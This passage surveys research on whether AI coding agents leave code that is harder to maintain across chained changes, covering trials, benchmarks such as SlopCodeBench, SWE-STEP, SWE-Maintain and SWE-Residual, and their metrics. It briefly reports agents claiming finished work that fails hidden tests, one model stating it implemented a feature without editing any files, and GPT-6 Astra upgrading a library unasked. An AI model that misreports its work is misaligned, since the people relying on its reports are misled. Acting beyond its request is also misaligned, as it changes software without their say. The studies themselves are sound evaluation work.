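Unlike the trials described so far, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had people work on the resulting code later. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants were each randomly given one of those solutions and extended it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to work with, those extending AI-assisted solutions should have been slower or produced worse code than those extending the others.

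Completion times in the second phase didn't differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. Nor did scores on CodeHealth, a commercial measure that starts at 10 and falls for each suspicious pattern in the code. A separate Bayesian analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was small at most and highly uncertain, with a slight CodeHealth improvement where the code's original author was a habitual AI user. CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, employs the lead researcher, but completion time doesn't depend on its product.

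In the first phase, people using AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median, and the estimated speedup for habitual users was 55.9%. These figures are less reliable than those from the second phase, because the study didn't randomly assign people to use AI. Only people who already used assistants habitually and liked them could join the AI group.

The trial ran in late 2024 and compared assisted hand-coding, using autocomplete and chat assistants, with coding without AI. Borg and colleagues state that it largely predates agents. It therefore offers some reassurance about assisted hand-coding but none about agents. A developer who delegates a whole feature may read none of the code, whereas one who accepts suggestions a few lines at a time reads most of it.

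Two details of the design also made a penalty less likely to appear. The researchers passed on only valid solutions, so the second group never received broken code. Pan and colleagues found a penalty for inheriting agent-written code only when that code failed its tests, and this filter would hide such a penalty. The second group also worked without AI, which a maintenance team in 2026 would probably use.

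The other difficulty is that the effect of a single change may be too small to detect. In the invented example with 3% growth per change for agents and 1% for assisted hand-coding, one change leaves a gap of 2%. The second phase had about 75 people, whose times vary a great deal, so no analysis could find a gap that small. After 50 changes at the same growth rates, work would take 2.7 times as long in the agent-written code as in the assisted code. A null result after one round therefore rules out severe damage from a single feature, but it doesn't test whether smaller damage accumulates over many changes.

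### Understanding the code afterwards

Gaps in developers' understanding could also accumulate slowly. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers had to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could write the correct code on request, and the other half coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had used a few minutes earlier.

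The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group averaged 67%. The quiz had 14 questions, according to DevClass (2026), so the gap amounts to two or three answers. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing queries.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four people who let it write everything finished fastest, but the groups that relied on it heavily averaged below 40% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors were the second-fastest group, and their type of use went with scores of 65% or more. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious engineers may simply have asked better questions.

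Other trials on learning found conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial outside programming in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain persisted a week later. Again, the people who gained used the assistant for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

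For a long project, the debugging result is the most worrying. If the software sends reminders to patients who cancelled, somebody has to work out why, possibly in code that nobody on the team wrote. The engineers in this trial were learning a new library, though, and the effect may be smaller for a developer who has known the codebase for five years. It may be larger with agents. Anthropic didn't test them, but it expects products such as Claude Code, its own agent, to affect skills more strongly. Some participants found OpenHands harder to follow than Copilot, which also suggests a larger effect with agents.

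### From hours to years

METR's first design can't detect whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. Each developer worked in a single codebase, on tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. If an AI-assisted change left messy code, it would slow later tasks in both groups. Using the same codebase for both groups makes the design good at measuring how long a single task takes, but it also means the design can't show what each method does to the codebase.

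Most of the trials are also too short to show whether an early speed advantage for agents lasts. METR's first 16 developers completed about 15 tasks each, roughly 30 hours of work. In the invented example, agent-written changes start to take longer than assisted ones only at the 28th change, after about 300 hours of assisted work. A trial that stopped after 15 changes would find agents faster on every one, and its results would look the same if the advantage were permanent.

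Assistants have been tested in longer trials. Borg and colleagues describe a study by Cui and others that combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, with 4,867 developers over two to eight months. Developers using GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The researchers' only indicator of quality was how often the code built successfully, so these trials can't show how much the code cost to change later.

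Measuring hours also misses changes in what people build. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the speedup on tasks that people did before they had AI, the speedup on tasks that they choose once they have it, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose an agent lets the dental team build a dashboard of reminder statistics in 4 hours that would have taken 40 by hand, a tenfold speedup. The team would never have spent 40 hours on a dashboard, and if it is worth as much as 8 hours of their old work, the gain in value is only twofold. Cunningham and Whitfill call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". The team must also keep the dashboard working for as long as the clinics use it, and the trials don't record that work either.

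The longest randomised trial of a coding agent comes from social science. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short to finish a paper, and the contrast between the groups was modest, since 25% of the control group used AI for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those given access. Still, a trial that ended after one week could have measured only the increase in projects started, not whether it led to more finished work.

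METR's ideas for future trials show how hard it is to run longer ones. It could run shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay, or give everybody a fixed task, as in its November pilot. Either option would reduce the problem of developers avoiding work without AI, but would be less like a real project that keeps changing. METR also considers assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. If those developers worked on separate codebases, the technical debt from each method would affect only that method's results. But METR expects this design to need more participants to detect an effect, and to have the most trouble finding developers willing to give up AI altogether.

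## Benchmarks in which agents extend their own code

Long trials with human developers are expensive and hard to recruit for. Running an agent costs only its tokens, so researchers can have it make a series of changes to the same program and track cost and errors over time.

Most benchmarks don't have agents extend their own code. SWE-bench, which is built from GitHub issues, gives the agent a snapshot of a real project and one issue to resolve, runs tests on the result, and then discards the agent's code. The next task starts from code that people wrote and reviewed.

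In such a test, an agent that left two copies of the dental software's reminder rule would get full marks, and it would start the next task from the human version, which has one copy. A high score shows that an agent can make a good change to code that people have kept in order, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent would make the fortieth change to code it wrote itself.

### How SlopCodeBench works

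*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own code, with no reset between tasks. The May 2026 revision has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests, and the requirements describe only the program's commands and outputs, so it chooses the internal structure itself.

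One of the problems asks for a program that searches source code. Its five checkpoints are:

1. Search a folder of Python files for an exact phrase or a text pattern, and print the position of each match.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too, and let a rule apply only to certain languages.
3. Match code by its structure. A rule may contain a placeholder such as $X, which stands for any single piece of code, and if $X appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
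4. Select particular kinds of code element, and fix the matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the first checkpoint with logic that works only for Python, but it must then rework it at the second and fifth. The third checkpoint is harder still for a program that only compares text, because matching by structure requires parsing the code. An agent that keeps each language's details in one place from the start has much less to redo. In one solution, most of the program's decisions ended up in a single 117-line function with a branch for every kind of rule.

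Orlanski and colleagues measure this sort of decay with a score they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. Two have complexity 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16. The third has complexity 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × 10 = 120. Only the third is above the threshold, so erosion is 120 ÷ 152, or 79%. If the agent split the third function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would drop to zero, although the program would contain the same decision points. Smaller functions are usually easier to read and test, but the sharp threshold means that a modest refactoring can change the score a lot.

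A separate score, verbosity, covers padding and repetition:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines of code

The 137 patterns include variables that the program uses only once and needless checks for empty lists. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. A 200-line program with 30 wasteful lines and 20 duplicated lines, including 10 that are both, has a verbosity of 40 ÷ 200, or 20%.

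### What 14.8% means

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.

The strict score alone understates the agents' ability. If an agent's search program prints two matches in the wrong order at the first checkpoint and the agent never fixes it, the program will fail the strict test at all five checkpoints, even if its support for Go, Rust and Java is perfect. The isolated score ignores the tests from earlier checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 scored 28.1% on it. The core score counts only the tests for behaviour that the requirements state or show explicitly. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% on this measure, just behind Opus 4.6 at 67.3%.

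The leading models therefore usually built the main thing the requirements asked for but got at least one detail wrong. On a real project, a user would report the wrong order and somebody would fix it. In the benchmark, the agent never learns that a test failed, so it has little reason to go back and fix the code. The core score isn't affected by this, but it also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last.

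### Rising costs and decaying structure

The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start. With an average of 5.4 checkpoints per problem, that is growth of about 19% per checkpoint. The invented example earlier assumed 3% per change for agents, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because each checkpoint adds a large feature to a program that starts out empty. By the end, the agent has much more code to read and more old behaviour to preserve. People would slow down too as a small program grew, but nobody timed them on these problems.

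The structure of the code also got worse. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had dropped the library and written nearly identical pairs of branches for each of seven options, and the function had grown to 240 lines.

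The benchmark's data give little support for the idea that decaying structure caused the rising costs and failures. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02). Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the number of lines, so size predicted later cost much better than tangled structure did. Eight checkpoints may be too few for structure to matter, or agents may cope with tangled code better than people do. Either way, a high erosion score is a warning sign and doesn't measure added cost.

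To find out whether agents' code is unusual, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agent code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
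| Share of histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The gap in levels is large, and only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. The gap in how often the code got worse is smaller, especially for verbosity, and the 53% for erosion is based on only 196 projects. The comparison is also biased against the agents, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote the verbosity patterns partly from wasteful code they had seen agents produce. Verbosity isn't always a fault, either. The human-maintained library Transformers scores 0.45, above the agents' average, because it has a separate file for each family of models.

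More importantly, the human projects are mostly larger and older than the agents' programs, and were written to solve different problems. A few bad functions change a small new program's score much more than a mature one's. Records of live projects that adopted agents are better evidence of how fast complexity grows in practice.

### What better instructions changed

In the main tests, the agents received little more than an instruction to implement the specification. Orlanski and colleagues also tried two more demanding prompts on three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as very large functions, heavy nesting and needless error handling. The "plan-first" prompt asks the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then restructure it.

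Both produced cleaner code. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average of the human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as before, except in GPT-5.4's runs with the anti-slop prompt. In the simple cost model, better instructions seem to improve the starting point more than the growth rate.

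The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the cleaner code wasn't more correct. Strict scores fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt. Some of these differences amount to two or three checkpoints and could be noise. Still, a team can't count on a paragraph of instructions to make code both cleaner and more correct.

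### Separating inherited code from hard tasks

Later checkpoints in SlopCodeBench may be harder simply because they require more. To separate this from the effect of agents building on their own code, a benchmark has to give them the same request twice, once on clean code and once on their own. Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Isolated Tasks* with SWE-STEP, a benchmark of 168 tasks made from 963 real pull requests in six Python projects. Each task is a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests, about one to three weeks of work for a developer.

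In the isolated setting, the codebase returns to the human version after every pull request. In the sequential setting, the agent keeps its code and its memory of the conversation, and the tests from earlier pull requests still apply. The published scores come from subsets of the full benchmark, and the strongest models ran only on the smallest subset, which has 15 chains and 80 pull requests.

| Model | Solved in isolation (of 80) | Solved in sequence (of 80) | Cost per chain, isolated | Cost per chain, sequential |
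|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 | $14.27 | $21.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 | $4.64 | $12.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 | $14.15 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 | $2.97 | $5.41 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 | $3.53 | $4.75 |

Shastry and colleagues conclude that isolated tests overstate success by up to 20 percentage points. Every model solved fewer requests in sequence and cost more, from 1.2 times as much for Gemini 3 Pro to 2.7 times for GPT-5.2. On a larger subset of 50 chains, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 56.5% to 36.6%. Giving the agent all the requests at once in a single document didn't help in most cases, and it cost more than giving them one at a time.

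Some of that gap comes from the agent confusing its tasks rather than writing bad code. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 of Sonnet 4.5's failures in the sequential setting, and in 20 of them the agent had gone back to solving an earlier request. In one case, it was supposed to fix a bug in how the data library pandas reads nested data, but it saw old test results in its workspace and reimplemented a grouping feature from two requests before. A team can avoid much of this confusion by starting a new conversation for each change. Aider, another agent, did considerably better when Shastry and colleagues cleared its memory after every pull request than when it kept the whole history.

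That finding is also relevant to a common objection to SlopCodeBench, that its agents are handicapped by starting each checkpoint with no memory. Memory would help if it preserved the reasons for earlier decisions, but a full transcript of earlier work can also do harm. A short file of design notes might work better, but neither benchmark tested one.

SWE-STEP also compares the agents' code with what people wrote for the same requests, which is fairer than comparing it with unrelated projects. On chains longer than five requests, the agents tended to add more complexity and technical debt than the human developers, whose changes sometimes reduced complexity. In the Haystack project, Gemini 3 Pro solved all seven requests in sequence, but the technical debt in its code jumped near the end, while the human version's stayed close to zero. This comparison covers only a few chains, and the scores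 moved erratically in projects where agents struggled to write working code, such as pandas.

### Large releases on human code

In *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), each of 48 tasks gives the agent one release of a human-written Python project and asks it to implement everything in the next release's notes. The original developers changed 21 files per task on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of single issues. Agents never build on their own earlier releases in this benchmark, so large, many-part requests are enough to cause a steep drop in the success rate. The 31 or so tasks that no agent solved combined an average of nearly 15 pull requests, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two.

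The harness mattered as much as the model in some cases. Le and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 25% as the best score, but GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% of the tasks with one harness and 4.2% with another. With only 48 tasks, a score of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 39%, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

Chen and colleagues' SWE-CI, the source of the regression definition used earlier, falls between these designs. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects. In each task, agents start from a human-written version of the project and have up to 20 rounds to reach a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each round, one agent studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

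Chen and colleagues score progress after each round as the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed. If the starting version passes 50 tests and the target passes 100, a version that passes 80 scores 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. A version that passes 40, fewer than at the start, scores −10 ÷ 50 = −0.2. Their EvoScore is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(i) ÷ Σ γⁱ

Here a(i) is the score after round i, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three rounds and another scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both average 0.4 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the first averages 0.49 and the second 0.31, because the second broke things it had earlier got right.

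Regressions were common. For most of the 20 models, fewer than a quarter of the tasks were free of regressions throughout, and only two Claude Opus models avoided them in more than half. The evidence that regressions accumulate is weaker. In later rounds, they became more frequent for 12 models but not for the other 8, and each regression broke fewer tests for 11 models. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents finish the easy requirements early and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which would produce this pattern even if the code were not getting worse.

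On the tasks they solved, agents in SWE-CI also changed fewer lines than the human developers, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench produced bloated code. Agents seem to make small, local changes when they edit established human code but write a lot of code when they start from nothing. Small changes can still leave the code with a worse structure, as the maintainability scores mentioned earlier suggest.

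### Newer models

All these results come from models that teams have since replaced. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, a leaderboard page from the data company that helped fund SlopCodeBench, lists scores for several later models. The table's figures for the two older models come from Snorkel AI's June 2026 version and differ slightly from the paper's.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
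|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 65.3% | $3.17 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 28.1% | 65.3% | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |

Correctness is improving slowly. GPT-6 Astra solved four more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 but cost more than twice as much. Opus 5.5 is more encouraging, because it beat Opus 4.6 on all three solve rates at less than a third of the cost. Erosion shows no steady improvement, and for all of these models it remains well above the human average of 0.34.

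*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) is the most thorough test of recent models. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, each with a budget of two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it release by release to version 5.5. In others, it speeds up existing libraries, adds features from later releases, or moves old web applications to newer frameworks. Each step starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one, and in most tasks the tests recheck earlier behaviour.

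Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Fable 5.1 completed 17.8% and GPT-6 Astra 6.9%. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no attempt by any model succeeded. If each step independently had a 56.8% chance of passing, an agent would complete a typical eight-step task only about 1% of the time. The actual rate is far higher because successes and failures come in clusters. A step passed 70.2% of the time after a success but only 14.1% of the time after a failure.

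Inherited mistakes would produce that pattern, but so would a mix of easy and hard tasks. SWE-STEP also runs its steps in isolation, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this, so their data can't separate the two explanations. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, the gap between the isolated and chained settings was 6 to 18 requests out of 80, which suggests that inherited mistakes explain some of the failures but not most of them. Orlanski and colleagues report that *EvoClaw* (2026), another benchmark of chained milestones from real projects, found a larger drop, from 80% to 38%.

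### Hidden tests and missing reviewers

A low score may reflect an unfair test. If the requirements can be read two ways and the hidden tests accept only one, a competent developer could also fail. Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewers flagged 61.1% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed their own problems and judged all of them solvable in principle, but they also dropped any problem that a frontier agent could solve in a single attempt, which lowers scores.

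Unfair tests can't fully explain these results, though. Agents in SWE-STEP saw the output of failed tests and had up to three rounds to respond, and they still did worse on their own code. In SWE-CI, one of the two agents read the failing tests directly. Multi-step SWE has a working reference solution for every step, and experienced engineers checked each task twice.

The failures in Multi-step SWE also show how hidden tests resemble real use. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time, and most models typically left more than an hour unused. When Opus 5.5 reported completion without reservations, its work still failed the hidden tests 26% of the time. The agents had mostly checked their work against the public tests or tests they had written, which repeat any misreading of the requirements.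 In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with something independent. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked and changed how the application handled two kinds of request. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. When the dental team restructures old code, it could likewise compare the result with its current release.

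The larger omission is that no person takes part in any of these benchmarks, even to review the code. Few teams would choose that arrangement for a product that has to last ten years. A reviewer might have stopped Opus 4.7 from writing seven copies of the same logic. The quality prompts are a poor substitute for review, since a general warning against large functions is less useful than a comment on a specific one. But a reviewer at the first checkpoint of the search problem wouldn't have known either that JavaScript and C++ would come later, and the reviewer's hours would add to the cost. Nobody has measured how much of the decay a reviewer would prevent.

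The benchmarks also lack a comparison group of people doing the same work by hand with AI assistance. The human code in SWE-STEP, SWE-EVO and SWE-CI passes all the tests because the researchers chose the tests to fit it. The developers may have broken things along the way and fixed them before the version that the researchers kept. The scores can show that agents become less reliable and more expensive as their own work accumulates, but not that assisted hand-coding would have done better over the same chain of changes.

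## Experiments that change who wrote the earlier code

When an agent fails the third change in a chain, the change may be hard in itself, or the agent's first two changes may have made it hard. In SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving agents the same requests on human-written code and on their own code. But the agents also kept their earlier conversations, and some failed because they confused old requests with new ones. The studies below carry over only the code from one change to the next.

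In the dental example, the researchers would start from two copies of the software, one where the team wrote the reminder feature and one where an agent built it from the same request. The same agent would then add phone notifications to each copy in a fresh session, and the same hidden tests would score both results. Any difference would come from the inherited code or from luck. Because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, these studies use hundreds of pairs.

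The two starting points still differ in more than who wrote them. The human code is the version the project accepted, after whatever review and repair it received, while the agent code is an unreviewed first attempt. A team that reviews its agents' pull requests would probably see a smaller gap than the one in these experiments.

### CodeThread

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built their pairs from existing benchmarks, using a method they call CodeThread. Each benchmark task has a real issue, the code from before the fix, the developers' fix and a set of tests. CodeThread splits it into two tasks:

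1. The researchers delete the bodies of the relevant functions and keep only their names and inputs.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it again.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that the old code passed and still fails the tests for the original issue.
4. The agent then tries to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from the agent's.

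The third step ensures that the agent's code passes the existing tests and that the second task remains to be done. Of 1,687 tasks in four benchmarks, 1,377 suited the method. They came from 78 projects in ten programming languages. Each of four models attempted every task once from each starting point.

The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 tasks that have results for all four models.

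| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code was the worse starting point in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some comparisons cover so few tasks that a single task is worth 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.2 on FeatBench. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where GLM 4.7 solved 117 tasks when it started from human code and 83 when it started from agent code. That 13.1-point drop is the largest of the 16, and the average over all the shared tasks and models is about 5.5 points. GPT-5 lost almost nothing on the two larger benchmarks.

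Averaged over the four models, the drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Refactoring depends most on the structure of the existing code, so it makes sense that its drop was the largest. But only 70 of the shared tasks were refactoring, and GPT-5 did slightly better on those when it started from agent-written code.

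To find out why agent code was worse, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 tasks that an agent solved from one starting point but not the other. In 64% of them, the agent succeeded only when it started from human code. They then fitted a statistical model to 405 of the cases to see which features were associated with that outcome.

The usual maintainability scores predicted almost nothing about which run succeeded, and whether the agent's earlier code was longer or more complex than the developers' had no detectable relation to the outcome. The clearest predictor in the earlier code was whether the agent had changed how it checked inputs or handled errors. Where it had, the odds that only the run starting from human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

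A complexity score counts branches, so one extra check barely changes it, but that check can change what every other part of the program receives. In one C program, the developers' function returned zero when an operation failed, which signalled the calling code to stop. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words, printed the message and continued. In a TypeScript application, the agent added a property that disabled a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. The next agent kept the property and copied it to a new option, and all nine tests for the follow-up task failed. Both agent versions had passed the existing tests.

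This explanation covers only part of the gap. A language model judged whether each failure came from the changed behaviour and attributed 54 of 262 (20.6%) to that cause. For nearly all the rest, it found another cause or could not tell. Labels from a language model can be wrong, but when a person checked 50 of the labels used in the statistical model, 48 correctly distinguished input or error handling from everything else.

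### SWE-Maintain

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three changes each. They first replayed the developers' own changes in order and checked that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, so if one of those tests fails during the experiment, an agent caused the failure.

The experiment tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on later changes, with one run in each pair starting from the developers' code and the other from the agent's own. All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code, by between 0.5 and 9.5 points. The gap averaged 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the runs labelled as the agent's own did 1.8 points better, which gives an idea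 of how much luck can affect the results.

One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads patches, which are text files that list changes to code. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first had to add a helper that accepts a patch as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so the program could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which removed the line-ending characters. Its code failed the hidden tests, but the agent could not see the results.

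The next task was to let the library's main constructor accept strings as well. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it reused the existing line-splitting logic in the constructor and failed for the same reason as before. The agent wrote the correct solution only when the surrounding code already contained a correct example. Part of the gap may therefore come from the help agents get from good human code, as well as from the harm done by their own.

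Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's inherited code passed all the earlier tests. In the table, "all tests" means the new change works and nothing from the earlier changes is broken.

| Later changes | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference, all tests | Difference, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
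| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Inherited code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The 14.0-point gap is partly a matter of definition, because an agent that inherits a broken test fails the stricter measure unless it also repairs the old fault. The new-task column avoids this problem, and agents that inherited failures still scored 7.6 points lower there, so the old faults also made new work harder.

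Pan and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the debt agents leave for later agents is mainly unrepaired failures, and that the code itself is no harder to change. They also tested six properties of the earlier change, such as its size and the number of other functions that depended on it, and found that none made the next change more likely to fail. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens on its own code.

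For passing code, the confidence interval on the strict measure rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. On the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a modest disadvantage is still possible. The 647 pairs with passing code were also easier. Agents starting from the developers' code passed everything in 54% of them, compared with 24% of the pairs where the inherited code was broken. It is still unclear whether working agent code is as good a base for hard changes as the developers' code.

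One of the study's examples shows how code that passes its tests can still cause failures later. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a job-scheduling library, work with Python 3, which had dropped the xrange function. The project's developer had defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code relied on the developer's definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the agent, because the people who wrote the later code already had the replacement. On a real team, whoever added that code would have noticed the error immediately and fixed it quickly.

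### Why broken code stays broken

An agent that notices an old fault could repair it, so the 1.9% in the table needs explaining. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation more cleanly, using 198 cases in which an agent had submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. It gave five newer models the original request, either with clean code or with the unfinished work already in place, and did not mention the earlier attempt.

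On tasks that involve changing a codebase, inheriting unfinished work lowered success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the typical inherited version already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started again.

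Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agent decides what is left to do based on the inherited work, without comparing that work with the request. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected an encryption feature, ran the visible tests, which passed, and submitted without changing any files. In its closing message, it said it had implemented the feature. Starting from clean code, the same model passed all 11 tests that the inherited version failed.

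People also tend to stick too closely to code they reuse, so the bias may not be unique to agents. The experiment did not test the simplest remedy, telling the agent that the earlier work might be wrong. Still, if a team opens a new session and repeats the request, the agent is unlikely to find what the last session missed.

Faults also spread when a change is too small. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from the developers' code, and 36.5% when they worked from their own accumulated code. On its own code, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 63% to 28% along the chain. The later bugs were not harder in themselves, because its rate rose from 61% to 76% when it started each bug from the developers' code.

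When the researchers could trace a later failure to one shared file, the cause was usually something the agent had left out earlier. In the medical-imaging library MONAI, for example, the developers' fix for one bug changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent had correctly changed the file it was supposed to change.

ChainSWE's runs from the developers' code separate a hard task from bad inherited code, although Pan and colleagues write that it cannot do so. Its 22-point gap is larger partly because Jin and colleagues chose bugs that touch the same code, and kept only chains in which a test model had solved more than half the bugs when starting from the developers' version. The tests for a later bug can also cover earlier fixes, so the fairer comparison is probably with SWE-Maintain's 14.0 points.

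*SWE-Milestone* (formerly EvoClaw; Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same build-up over longer chains. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but faults accumulated faster than the agents repaired them, and progress eventually stalled.

### Why the two main studies disagree

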